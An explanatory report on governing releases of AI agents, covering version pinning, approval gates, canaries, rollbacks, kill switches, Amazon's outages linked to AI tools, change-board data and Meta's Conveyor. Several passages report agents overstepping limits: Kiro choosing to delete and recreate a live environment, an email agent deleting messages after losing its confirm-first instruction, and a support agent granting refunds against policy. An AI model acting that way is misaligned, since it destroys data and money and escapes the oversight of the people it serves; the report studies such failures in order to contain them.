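# Human approval and automated rollback in the release of AI agents

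## What is released when an AI agent changes, and who decides

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task over several steps and act on other systems. It may look up an order, change a customer record or send a payment. Experts have not agreed on a definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists some degree of independent planning, decision-making and action as the usual features. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots because their models do not control how the work proceeds.

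Companies often change their agents by switching to a newer model, rewriting an instruction, adding a tool or raising a spending limit. Each time, a person or an automated system has to decide whether the new version goes live, how fast it spreads and when to withdraw it. Ordinary software raises the same questions, and *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how Google ships software, traces most of the company's incidents to newly released programs or settings. Agents add a complication because much of their behaviour comes from plain-language instructions, which anyone with access can edit in a minute and whose effects are hard to predict from the text.

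### The parts of an agent version

Suppose that an online shop runs a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. It has six parts.

| Part | In the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model | The language model that processes the customer's message and selects the next step |
| Instructions | Standing text: the returns policy, the tone, when to pass a customer to staff |
| Tools | Functions the model can call, such as "look up order" and "issue refund" |
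| Permissions | Which records the agent can open, and the largest refund it can issue alone |
| Memory settings | What carries over from earlier messages and earlier conversations |
| Surrounding software | Code that connects the model to the tools, filters messages and keeps logs |

An *agent version* is one fixed combination of all six, so a change in any row makes a new version. A *release* is the decision and the process that put an agent version into use with real users or real systems.

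Commercial platforms follow roughly this logic. In an example from Anthropic's *Define your agent*, the documentation of a service for building agents, adding the sentence "Always write tests." to a coding agent's instructions creates a new version number. Version snapshots on a Google Cloud customer-service platform store instructions, tools and guardrails but not evaluation runs, so they omit the test results on which somebody accepted the agent. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers, count permissions and approval policies among the things a version must specify. If the shop raises the refund limit from $50 to $500, it has a different agent even though the instructions are the same. Ge, Feng and colleagues also point out that even a complete record of a version does not settle whether anyone should release it.

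Adding one sentence to an agent's instructions can make the agent noticeably worse. In *Managed Agents tutorial*, Nowicki (2026) builds an agent that sorts support tickets among four teams and tests it on 20 tickets, five per team. Version 1 misroutes only one, a billing ticket. A product manager then adds a rule: any ticket that mentions API usage, rate limits, quotas or request volume goes to the platform team, before any other consideration. The fictional company bills by usage, so customers with billing questions mention API usage too. Version 2 gets only two of the five billing tickets right, down from four, and still routes all the others correctly. The size of the drop means little, because five tickets are a tiny sample and Nowicki designed the demonstration to go wrong. But it is plausible that a rule about one subject would change how an agent handles another. A *regression* is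 any respect in which a new version is worse than the one it replaces, and this one appeared in billing tickets, which the manager had no reason to check.

A new model can also require new instructions. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the agents that answer customers at the bank Nubank. When the team moved its card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up customer data before it replied. GPT-4.1 had inferred that it should do this, but GPT-5 followed instructions more strictly, and the prompt did not mention the lookup. Adding one instruction restored the behaviour. The GPT-5 variant then failed less often on every check except conciseness, and it did better with real customers. Nubank now treats model upgrades "as first-class prompt changes" and runs the full set of tests before each one. Gupta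 and colleagues write that a fix to one step of a routine does not require re-testing the entire prompt, though Nowicki's billing tickets are a reason to re-test it anyway.

### One change, from proposal to full use

A manager at the shop wants to add a sentence to the refund agent's instructions: "If a parcel is more than ten days late, refund the customer without asking for proof." The checks below can come in a different order, and few organisations use them all.

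The new version first runs against a set of past conversations, and software scores the results. If the score falls below a threshold, the release stops. This is an *automated gate*, a point where test results or live measurements determine whether a release continues, without a person deciding. At Nubank, only versions that match or improve on the current scores continue.

The release then waits at an *approval gate* until a named person approves it. Here, the shop's head of customer service reads the new sentence and the test results, and approves the release. Agent platforms may not provide such a gate. On the one Nowicki uses, anyone with an access key can update an agent, and live software that requests the agent by name alone gets the new instructions at its next session. Nowicki's remedy is to *pin* the version, which means having live software request an exact version number. Staff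 can then create new versions freely, but none serves customers until someone changes the pinned number, and that change goes through review.

The shop now tries a *shadow run*, in which the new version processes real inputs but its outputs have no effect. Each customer message goes to both versions, the customer receives only the old version's reply, and staff compare the two replies. Google calls this technique "teeing" and warns that the copy can interfere with the original where the two share stored data. The refund agent needs particular care because a shadow version with a working refund tool would pay people twice. Customers also respond only to the old version's replies, so once the two versions' replies diverge, the rest of the conversation is poor evidence about the new version.

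Only live work can settle the rest. The shop gives the new version a *canary*: a small first share of conversations, which it compares with the conversations still going to the old version (the control). Nubank started each variant of its card-delivery agent at 1 percent of traffic. Google gives the arithmetic for a 5 percent canary in which a fifth of requests fail:

$$0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.01$$

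Only 1 percent of all requests fail, whereas 20 percent would have failed in a full release. But a 1 percent error rate across the whole service may look like ordinary noise, so the shop has to measure canary and control separately to detect a bad canary. It also has to measure them over the same period, since comparing this Monday with last Sunday would mix the effect of the new sentence with the effect of the weekend.

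The *bake time* is the period spent collecting measurements before the next stage. Google advises that a canary last at least as long as one complete unit of work, which for a web page means seconds. If the shop needs two weeks to find out whether a "late" parcel had actually arrived, a one-day bake time will make the new sentence look better than it is.

In a *staged rollout*, the share of users who get the new version rises to 10 percent, then to half, then to everyone, as long as the metrics remain acceptable at a check between stages. Small early stages can reveal obvious problems such as crashes, but subtler measures need the data from larger stages to be reliable.

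Suppose that at the 10 percent stage the shop discovers many refunds for parcels that had arrived on time. It performs a *rollback*, which means restoring the earlier version. With pinned versions this only requires changing one number, although rollbacks can themselves go wrong. The rollback doesn't recover the money already refunded. Ge and colleagues point out more generally that when an agent is returned to an earlier state, a separate mechanism is needed to compensate for its effects on outside systems. For the shop, that mechanism is probably a person emailing customers to ask for the money back.

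After a rollback, conversations already under way may continue on the withdrawn version while new ones start on the restored one. Ending the earlier conversations takes a *kill switch*, a control that immediately stops a running agent or removes its access, without restoring anything. Other controls are easy to mistake for a kill switch. For example, an operator on Anthropic's platform can archive an agent, which blocks new sessions, but according to Anthropic, existing sessions continue to run.

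### Approving a version and approving an action

By approving one sentence, the head of customer service also approved thousands of refunds that she will never see. *Action approval*, by contrast, is consent to a single act of a running agent. The shop might require it for every refund over $200: the agent prepares the payment, and a member of staff releases or refuses it. IMDA describes arrangements ranging from approval of every action, through approval only at critical steps such as a payment above a set amount, to audits by people after the agent has acted. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk by whether it can change data, whether its effects are reversible and how much money is at stake, then using the rating to decide when the agent must pause. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* notes that large refunds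 are among the cases OpenAI's guide recommends handing to a person.

Neither kind of consent can replace the other. If the new sentence leads to thousands of undeserved $30 refunds, each one falls under the $200 limit, and even a clerk who saw a few would find each one plausible. The fault is visible only in the pattern, so whoever judges the version has to catch it. But a good version can still receive a $900 claim from a customer with a forged receipt, and in that case the clerk is the useful safeguard.

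Action approval also depends on the version that contains it. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) recounts the experience of Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, who had told her email agent to confirm before acting. This worked on a small dummy inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction and began deleting messages. She had to switch off her computer to stop it. Her approval requirement was a line of text in the agent's instructions. A requirement in the payment software, which holds the money until a clerk releases it, does not depend on the model retaining an instruction. Switching off the computer worked as a kill switch, but it could not by itself restore the deleted messages. Rolling back to an earlier version of the agent would not have restored them either.

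### People and measurements as judges of a release

The first reason to have a person decide is that a person can notice harms nobody thought to measure. DigitalToday, relaying a CNBC report, cites an IBM vice president on a customer-service agent that approved refunds on its own, against company policy. Amla (2026), a consultant at the technology company Kyndryl, describes what appears to be the same case and adds that a customer had persuaded the agent to grant a refund and then left a very positive public review. The conversation would have scored well on customer satisfaction, the measure most support teams care about, but a supervisor reading the transcript would have seen the problem at once, even without having predicted it.

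Measures can also mislead in more ordinary ways. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's satisfaction score can rise just because it passes difficult or angry customers to staff and keeps the easy ones. The language models that score Nubank's conversations are also imperfect. After careful tuning, they matched the majority verdict of three human analysts in 73 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the question. People also choose what to measure. Google warns that overly strict limits raise false alarms, that loose ones let bad versions through, and that operators may come to ignore or disable a noisy check.

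Defenders of automation can reply that a person at an approval gate has seen only test results, and some defects appear only under real traffic. A canary release can expose such a defect to a few customers and trigger a rollback before a committee could meet. Companies that release often also release small changes, which are easier to diagnose and reverse. Nubank tried ten variants of its card-delivery agent in live use, and the versions that improved most on offline tests also gained most in customer satisfaction. That is decent evidence that measurement can guide releases, but the team had used the same test scores to discard unpromising variants, so nobody knows how satisfied customers would have been with those.

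Reviewers also become less attentive over time. Computer Weekly reports that IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much after it has worked well for a while. An approver who has passed forty good versions of the refund agent may well skim the forty-first. IMDA recommends monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. A reviewer who answers in four seconds and has never refused anything adds little besides delay. IMDA also concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent work becomes impractical at scale.

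Much of the disagreement is about whether a metric that somebody already collects will reveal a harm while the shop can still repair it. Existing metrics nearly always reveal a crash in time, but they reveal that a refund policy has become too generous only if someone thought to track refunds.

### Vendor and deployer

Another company built the language model in the shop's refund agent. The *vendor* is the company that supplies the model or the finished agent, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses the agent and is responsible for its effects. The deployer cannot easily disclaim that responsibility. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied responsibility for a refund policy that its chatbot had made up, but it still had to pay.

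Two parties can therefore decide on the same release. The vendor decides that a new model is good enough for its customers in general, and the shop decides whether to run the refund agent on it. The vendor can examine the model closely but has not tested it against this shop's returns policy. The shop knows its policy but may not know what changed in the model.

A deployer can decide whether to adopt a vendor's update only if its settings don't apply the update automatically. Anthropic, for example, maintains ready-made "skills" for agents, such as one for spreadsheets. According to Anthropic, a deployer can pin a skill to a version, but the platform uses the latest if no version is specified. In that case, when Anthropic releases a new version, the deployer's agent changes without anyone at the deployer approving it.

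*Recursive Governance* (2026), a paper on managing risk in agent systems, explains why ordinary procedures miss this. Change control, a company's process for reviewing changes to its own systems, starts when someone inside the company proposes a change, and nobody there proposed the vendor's new model. Monitoring can also fail, because the shop's baseline for normal behaviour comes from the old model. Comparisons with that baseline may set off false alarms or, worse, give false reassurance. The paper recommends suspending the agent at once, discarding the old baseline, testing again and reinstating the agent only after it passes. The shop could then have to process refunds by hand for days, whenever the vendor chose to change the model. Pinning the old model avoids the interruption for as long as the vendor keeps that model available.

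## Sign-off by senior staff: Amazon after its AI-linked outages

Amazon both sells and uses Kiro, a coding agent that its cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), launched in July 2025. Customers use it to write and change software, and Amazon's own engineers use it on the systems that run AWS. In this case, approval applies to changes that an agent makes or suggests rather than to new versions of the agent, but the organisation must still decide who has to agree before anyone alters a live system. After a run of outages between December 2025 and March 2026, Amazon reportedly gave senior engineers the job of approving such changes.

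### The Kiro outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025 AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, failed in part of mainland China for 13 hours. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* is the main account and draws on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let the AI agent Kiro make changes to the system, and it decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings on which the service ran. The exact request to Kiro is not public, but a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the AI "resolve an issue without intervention", so Kiro was probably working on a fault. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a normal way to clear a fault when no customer depends on that environment.

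The outage did little damage. In a public reply in February 2026, Amazon said that it affected one service in one of the company's 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. Two months before this outage, AWS had a far worse one that lasted 15 hours and took ChatGPT offline.

A change like this would normally have needed a second person's approval. Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers involved did not need anyone else's approval. Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error". It said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that any other tool, or a person typing commands by hand, could have done the same harm with those permissions. Amazon added that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. That leaves open whether the engineer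 had switched off the requests or had approved the deletion.

Amazon is right that the permissions made the outage possible, and an engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the live system. But an engineer might well have hesitated first. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper's sources gave error rates, so the public can't tell whether they are.

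The dispute matters less for the question of approval than it seems, because in both accounts an agent had permission to delete a live system and no second person reviewed the deletion. Kiro inherited the permissions of whoever started it. Because permissions are part of an agent version, an engineer with too broad a role was running a more powerful version of Kiro than anyone had meant to approve. Kiro's requests for authorisation would not have brought in a second person, since they go to the engineer who wants the fault fixed.

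AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. Three employees told the Financial Times that an older assistant, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon first responded that this incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon later publicly called the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false".

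### The retail outages of March 2026

On 2 March 2026, customers on Amazon's shopping site saw wrong delivery times at checkout. NDTV, citing Business Insider's report on internal documents, reported about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and named Amazon's assistant Q as one of the triggers. On 5 March, the site and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases or check prices. According to the documents, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders because of that outage.

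Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the retail site's technology, devoted the next weekly operations meeting to the problem. His briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single fault did widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the note also included a rule that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions.

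Amazon answered on 11 March that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, presumably the one on 2 March, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that let one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

Much of this dispute is about wording. If an engineer acts on an agent's bad advice, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code, so Treadwell's original phrase and Amazon's denial can both be accurate. "Unrelated to AI" is harder to accept for an outage in which an engineer followed an AI tool's wrong answer. But Amazon has a good case on the larger outage, on 5 March. According to the internal documents, a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process caused it, and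 NDTV's account does not link that change to AI.

### Whether the sign-off rule still stands

Amazon denies that the rule ever existed as reported. In its March statement, it said reports of "new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools" were false. A spokesperson repeated the denial for Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, saying it was inaccurate that junior and mid-level engineers need senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change. The evidence against the denial is a note from a senior vice-president, which journalists read.

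In the same period, Amazon introduced another measure that is much better documented, a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 "Tier-1" systems, those that directly affect shoppers. Treadwell wrote that it would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail business. The measures have different triggers, though press coverage often conflated them.

| Measure | What triggers it | Who or what must approve | Standing |
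|---|---|---|---|
| AWS peer review | Access to production | A colleague | Amazon confirms it |
| Senior sign-off | An AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level engineer | A more senior engineer | The Financial Times reports it; Amazon denies it |
| Code safety reset | A code change to one of about 335 retail systems | Two reviewers, plus automated checks against central reliability rules | Business Insider reports it from internal documents; temporary |

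The reset may reconcile the accounts. It required two reviewers for everyone who works on a critical system, which is a new approval requirement but not one specific to "engineers working with AI tools". Perhaps Treadwell's note described a plan that Amazon widened, or dropped, within days. If the reset began with the meeting, its 90 days ended in early June 2026. There is no public sign that Amazon extended it, or that senior sign-off survives as a separate policy. Of the three measures, only the peer review at AWS can confidently be called current.

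### What a senior engineer could have caught

The case for a second approver is strongest for the Kiro outage. The request would have amounted to "delete this live environment and build it again", so the danger would have been obvious from the wording. Almost any competent colleague would have questioned it, and the check would have taken a minute.

A senior engineer who knew that the wiki was out of date might have helped in the 2 March outage, but one who trusted it would have approved the change. It would also be hard to tell when the rule applies, because if an engineer reads an agent's advice and then makes the change by hand, nothing in the change shows that AI was involved. The rule would depend on junior engineers reporting their own use of AI, and they would have to wait for sign-off each time they did.

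The 5 March change bypassed an existing approval process, so requiring another signature would only have added a step that the engineer could also skip. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* also reports that Treadwell named bypassed authorisation as one cause of the wider trend, along with weak safeguards in the systems that control other systems. The remedy for a bypass is software that blocks the deployment of any change without a recorded approval.

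Amazon's own diagnosis, that mistakes spread too far, suggests a remedy other than sign-off. Approval lowers the chance that a bad change goes live, but it doesn't limit how many shoppers encounter the change once it is live. A canary and a staged rollout do that. Quinn (2026), who advises companies on their AWS bills, makes a similar point more bluntly in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. Quinn writes that Amazon's version "is… not the defense Amazon thinks it is", since it implies there weren't enough safeguards to keep one person's bad information from breaking things broadly.

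### Approval boards at banks and insurers

Three outages are too few to judge sign-off by senior staff. Financial firms have far more experience of it, because they commonly put large changes before a change advisory board, a committee that assesses, authorises and schedules changes to computer systems. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, examined how this works in practice. Its *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) analysed over a million changes that a sample of firms made to live systems in 2019, along with operational figures from 23 firms.

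About 1.6 percent of all changes led to an incident. The rate was 3.8 percent (2,600 incidents from nearly 68,000 changes) for changes that firms classed as "major", which usually need the board's approval. The boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. The FCA concluded that many boards may work as "flight control", coordinating changes without giving much assurance that they are sound.

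The high approval rate is weak evidence of poor review, because most changes are fine and any sensible board would approve most of them. If a board approved 920 of 1,000 major changes, about 35 of the 920 would cause an incident at the FCA's rate. Even a board with perfect foresight would have approved the other 885, or 96 percent of the 920.

How much the board helped depends on how many of the 80 rejected changes would have failed. If the board had picked them at random, about three would have. If it was good at spotting faulty changes, the number might be 40, which would mean it prevented more than half of the incidents that would otherwise have happened. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because the rejected changes never ran. A firm could learn something about its own board by slipping a few changes with known faults into the queue and counting how many the board rejected.

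Boards that rejected nothing could still have helped if engineers who expected hard questions fixed weak changes before submitting them, or never submitted them. This is plausible, but the FCA's figures can neither confirm it nor rule it out. The higher failure rate of major changes is weak evidence against the boards, since firms send them the riskiest changes. People at the FCA's workshops attributed the failures to complexity and to the difficulty of breaking major changes into smaller ones.

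Firms shorten some of the usual checks to make emergency changes quickly, yet only 1.5 percent of these changes led to a new incident, slightly below the average for all changes. This is some evidence that the full procedure adds little, though the FCA warns that when an emergency change fails, staff may not record a new incident because they already have one open for the original problem.

Firms whose change management arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones, so none of this is a case against governance in general. The FCA also had concerns about heavy reliance on peer review and manual testing, which it called prone to human error.

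### How delay makes releases larger

DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams, found no evidence in its 2019 survey that formal approval by people outside the team, such as a board or a senior manager, was associated with a lower rate of failed changes. Outside approval was associated with slower delivery. DORA's explanation is that finished changes pile up while they wait for approval, and the team then releases them in a large batch, which is riskier than releasing them one at a time.

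A little arithmetic shows where the extra risk comes from. Suppose that each change has a 2 percent chance of being faulty, independently of the others. A team that releases every change as soon as it is ready runs a 2 percent risk with each release. If 40 changes wait for a monthly meeting and go out together, the chance that the release contains at least one fault is

$$1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 0.55$$

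With or without the delay, the team should expect 0.8 faulty changes in 40, so part of the higher failure rate comes from counting by release. The real problems come after release, when engineers have to find the fault among 40 changes and a rollback withdraws the good changes along with the bad. Changes that are harmless alone can also interfere with each other, and 40 changes make 780 possible pairs.

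DORA reports that its data supported this explanation. The FCA's data partly support it too, since firms with smaller and more frequent releases had higher success rates. But firms that described more of their work as "DevOps", a way of organising software teams that usually speeds up releases, had slightly more failures. The FCA thought its sample was too small to draw a firm conclusion from this.

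Neither body ran an experiment. A firm with fragile old systems may set up an approval board because its changes keep failing, and in a survey that board would look useless even if it had prevented worse failures. Better survey controls might fix this, but the age of the data is a separate problem.

Both sets of findings date from 2019, before anyone wrote software with agents. DORA's preference for peer review assumes that the author understands the change and can explain it. When an agent wrote the change, the reviewer may be the first person to work out what it does, which makes a second reader more valuable than in 2019. Agents can also produce a large change in one go, so a batch can be too big to review even when no delay has caused changes to pile up.

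DORA's finding concerns approvers outside the team, who may not understand the change they are reviewing, so it does not necessarily count against Amazon's reported rule. A senior engineer on the same team is closer to the peer reviewer DORA recommends. But DORA does warn against responding to instability with more process, because the added delay makes batches of changes larger and leads to more failures.

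### Reviewers' load and approval by habit

Whether Amazon's senior engineers could have kept up with sign-offs depends on how much they had to review. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026), again relaying Business Insider, reports that Amazon expected at least 25 retail teams to raise their output tenfold during the year and pushed others to triple theirs.

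A senior engineer who signs off six changes a day and spends 20 minutes on each would spend two hours a day on reviews. If the team's output tripled, the reviews would take six hours, and if it rose tenfold, they would take 20. To handle the tenfold increase in the original two hours, the engineer would have to approve each change in two minutes. Otherwise the changes would wait, and the batches would grow as DORA describes. A rule that adds approvals without adding approvers therefore leads to longer hours of review, less time per change, a backlog, or some mixture of these.

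Amazon was cutting staff at the time. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* argues that sign-off adds to the workload of a team that has lost more than 30,000 people since October 2025. That figure covers corporate staff of every kind, and Roytburg writes that the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, so it is weak evidence of how many senior engineers remain. But several engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the outages.

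Evidence from other workplaces suggests that AI tools also reduce the attention available for review. ActivTrak, which makes workplace-monitoring software, analysed the activity of 164,000 workers. According to Roytburg, citing a Wall Street Journal report, time spent on email and messaging more than doubled after workers adopted AI tools, while time for focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9 percent. The analysis did not measure code review, so it can't show that senior engineers at Amazon reviewed code less carefully.

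Incentives can encourage quick approval too. In an October 2026 memo to Amazon's engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) acknowledges that the company had in some cases measured teams by counts of code changes and reviews. Terkowitz calls such metrics "deeply flawed" and warns of bad results if they become targets, but adds that they have so far tracked the outcomes that matter quite well. An engineer credited for the number of reviews has a reason to approve quickly, since a refusal usually means an argument and a second review.

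The clearest sign of approval by habit is still the FCA's finding that a group of boards went a year without refusing a change, though that could have an innocent explanation. The newer figures show that reviewers now have more changes each and less uninterrupted time to read them, which adds to the pressure to approve by habit.

### The kind of sign-off that the evidence supports

The evidence favours requiring a second approver for changes that could do serious damage, and choosing that person for their knowledge of the system rather than their rank. Whether a change needs a second approver should depend on what it can affect. Amazon's reset worked this way, by selecting 335 critical systems, and DORA likewise recommends flagging high-risk changes for extra scrutiny while peer review and automated tests handle the rest. A rule based on the use of AI would require a second approval for an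 agent's harmless edit to a help page, but not for a dangerous change that an engineer typed by hand.

Anthropic has adopted a similar division for Claude Code, its coding agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes layers of automated checks and AI review, with human approval depending on the risk. The stated aim is to reduce the time people spend on review without causing more regressions or incidents. Meta goes further and lets many releases proceed without a person deciding.

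For the shop with the refund agent, this would mean requiring a second approver to raise the refund limit from $50 to $500, but only automated tests to reword the greeting. The approver should see a single change, small enough to read, and the software should block the new limit until the approval is recorded. The approver also needs the authority to stop the release. OpenAI's testers lacked that authority in April 2025, when the company released an update to GPT-4o despite their doubts.

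## Release without a human decision: Meta's Conveyor

Meta releases most of its server software without anyone approving the individual release. Engineers decide in advance which tests a new version must pass, how fast it spreads and which measurements will stop it. A deployment system called Conveyor then applies those rules to each version. *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's nine years of experience with the system. The paper predates the widespread use of AI agents, but it is an unusually detailed account of what automated gates catch and miss.

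### How a release proceeds

A release starts when an engineer's change enters Meta's shared code base. Conveyor then builds the program and runs its tests. Some tests check single components, some check how several services work together, and some replay recorded user traffic to compare the new version's performance with the old one's. If a test fails, the release stops. Since tests can't reveal every defect, Conveyor also checks the new version as it goes live.

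Grubic and colleagues explain this with a key-value store, a simple database that returns whatever is stored under a given key, such as one user's settings. The store runs as 12 instances of the same program, six in region X and six in region Y. It divides its data into 500 pieces, and three instances hold each piece. If two of those three are offline at once, the piece becomes unavailable. Even a flawless new version could therefore cause an outage if the wrong instances restarted together. The update runs as follows:

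1. Conveyor orders an update of three instances in region X, called X1, X2 and X3.
2. A small program written by the store's owners works out which of them can safely be offline together. It allows X1 and X3 first, then X2 once those two are running again.
3. The bake time begins. Conveyor repeatedly compares the error rate, response time and user engagement of the three updated instances with the same measures from before the update.
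4. If the measures stay within their limits, Conveyor updates the other nine instances and checks those in a similar way.
5. If a check fails, Conveyor by default restores the old version.

A quarter of this store gets the new version first and the rest gets it in a single phase, so any fault that doesn't show up in the first three instances will reach the whole store. Many services at Meta start smaller, releasing to 1 percent of instances, then 10 percent, then all. One storage service's release has more than 20 phases, with an hour of bake time in each early phase, and usually takes two working days.

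FrontFaaS, which runs the code behind Meta's web pages on more than half a million machines, gets a new version every three hours, so each release has to move quickly. Meta's own employees receive the version first, then 2 percent of production traffic, then everyone else. Every minute, Conveyor averages fatal errors, unavailable instances and the rate of error messages over the previous three minutes, and compares the results with the three minutes before the deployment began. If they rise too far in one region, updates pause there, and if too much of the service is paused, Conveyor rolls back the release.

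One of Conveyor's gates depends on engineers reporting bugs in shared code. When they report one, Conveyor cancels the waiting releases of programs that contain it. Engineers report only about one such bug a day, but the cancellations affect about 14 percent of all programs due for release.

### How often releases fail

In early 2018, 12 percent of Meta's services had fully automated deployment. By spring 2023, Conveyor managed more than 30,000 pipelines, each a series of steps that releases one program or model. Of the pipelines for services that run in containers (Meta's standard packaging for programs), 97 percent were fully automated, with 55 percent releasing every change as soon as it passed its tests and 42 percent releasing on a fixed schedule, mostly daily or weekly.

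The figures below cover three weeks in April and May 2023. The largest services are also part of the first column.

| | Regular services | Largest services | Machine-learning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelines with no manual validation | 97% | 72% | 99.9% |
| Deployments that failed | 5.4% | 6.2% | 14.3% |
| Finished deployments that developers later reverted or patched | 0.92% | 3.14% | 0.012% |
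| Deployments in which a person overrode an alarm | 11.5% | 41.3% | 0.0025% |

Grubic and colleagues write that Conveyor caught most of the failed deployments in early phases, with little or no effect on users. But their more detailed data show that failures in deployments with several phases came either very early or very late, and some faults, such as a slight slowdown, were detectable only at scale. They recommend updating one whole region midway through a rollout, so that such faults appear before the last phase.

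The 0.92 percent estimates how many faulty versions got past every check. Grubic and colleagues call it an upper bound because developers sometimes revert a version for other reasons, such as a quick test. But it is an upper bound only on the faults that somebody noticed. At British financial firms, many of which use approval boards, 1.6 percent of changes caused incidents. Comparing the two rates gives little evidence about which method is safer, because a manual revert is not the same as an incident.

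People do more in this system than one would expect from the 97 percent figure. In about one in nine deployments of regular services, and two in five deployments of the largest services, the health checks raised an alarm and a person let the deployment continue. The largest services make up less than half a percent of pipelines but use 80 percent of Meta's computing capacity, so a mistake in them would do the most damage. Of these services, 28 percent keep a human decision before the final stage, mainly because their health checks are so complex that no threshold gives both few false alarms and few missed faults.

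The machine-learning column is harder to interpret. Developers almost never reverted or patched a finished model. The checks may have worked very well, or nobody may notice when a model's predictions get slightly worse, or the next model may replace a bad one before anyone needs to intervene.

Meta does not appear to have updated the 97 percent figure, but it has published newer figures on false alarms. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that every code and configuration change now passes through the company's health checks, and that the false-alarm rate fell from 12.1 to 2.7 percent over a year. Two senior engineers examined 500 random failures and found only slight under-reporting. The paper has no matching figure for missed faults, a serious gap because loosening every threshold would also have reduced false alarms. To guard against this, engineers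 can replay a check's new definition on 30 days of past data before changing the check, and see both the false alarms and the real incidents it would have flagged.

Other companies use the same method. *FIRE* (2026), a paper on experiments that involve live systems, groups Conveyor with three other systems that compare old and new versions during a limited rollout. According to Slack's *Deploy safety*, many of the company's automatic rollbacks limited the effect on customers to less than 10 minutes.

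The payments company Stripe (2024) explains in its annual letter that it releases a change first to one machine, then to 0.5, 1, 5 and 20 percent of traffic and onwards, while software monitors 55,000 metrics. If anything looks abnormal, traffic automatically returns to the old version. On 8 February 2024, a faulty change still reached 1 percent of Stripe's most critical traffic. The incident lasted six minutes, and the three worst-affected customers had 39, 15 and 12 failed payments. Stripe called it the company's biggest incident of the year so far, which is good evidence for keeping the early stages of a release small.

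*The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that Stripe released its payments software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases, or 18 percent. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a blog post rather than a document from Stripe. It also seems to conflict with Stripe's letter, which mentions about 400 deployments a day for one core service, so the two probably count different things. As paddo notes, Stripe has not said how many of the rollbacks were false alarms. If 5 percent of the releases were faulty and the checks caught all of them, about 300 rollbacks were justified and 800 were not.

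### How many tasks a canary needs

What a team can learn from a canary depends mainly on how many tasks the canary handles. Meta can send 2 percent of its traffic to a new version and still collect a huge number of requests within minutes. The shop with the refund agent has too little traffic to do the same.

Suppose that the new version of the refund agent pays the wrong person in a fraction $p$ of conversations. Each conversation avoids this failure with probability $1-p$. If failures are independent, all $n$ conversations avoid it with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

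$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations, a canary of 5,000 gives

$$1-0.9999^{5000} \approx 0.39$$

The canary will probably show nothing wrong. For a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once, the shop needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 30{,}000$$

A useful shortcut is $3/p$. If the shop has 1,000 conversations a day and sends 5 percent of them to the canary, the canary will take 600 days to reach 30,000 conversations. After full release, the same fault would send money to the wrong person about once every ten days.

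The shortcut also works in reverse. If 5,000 conversations pass without a wrong payment, the shop can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3 in 5,000, or about 1 in 1,700, but it can't conclude that the fault is absent.

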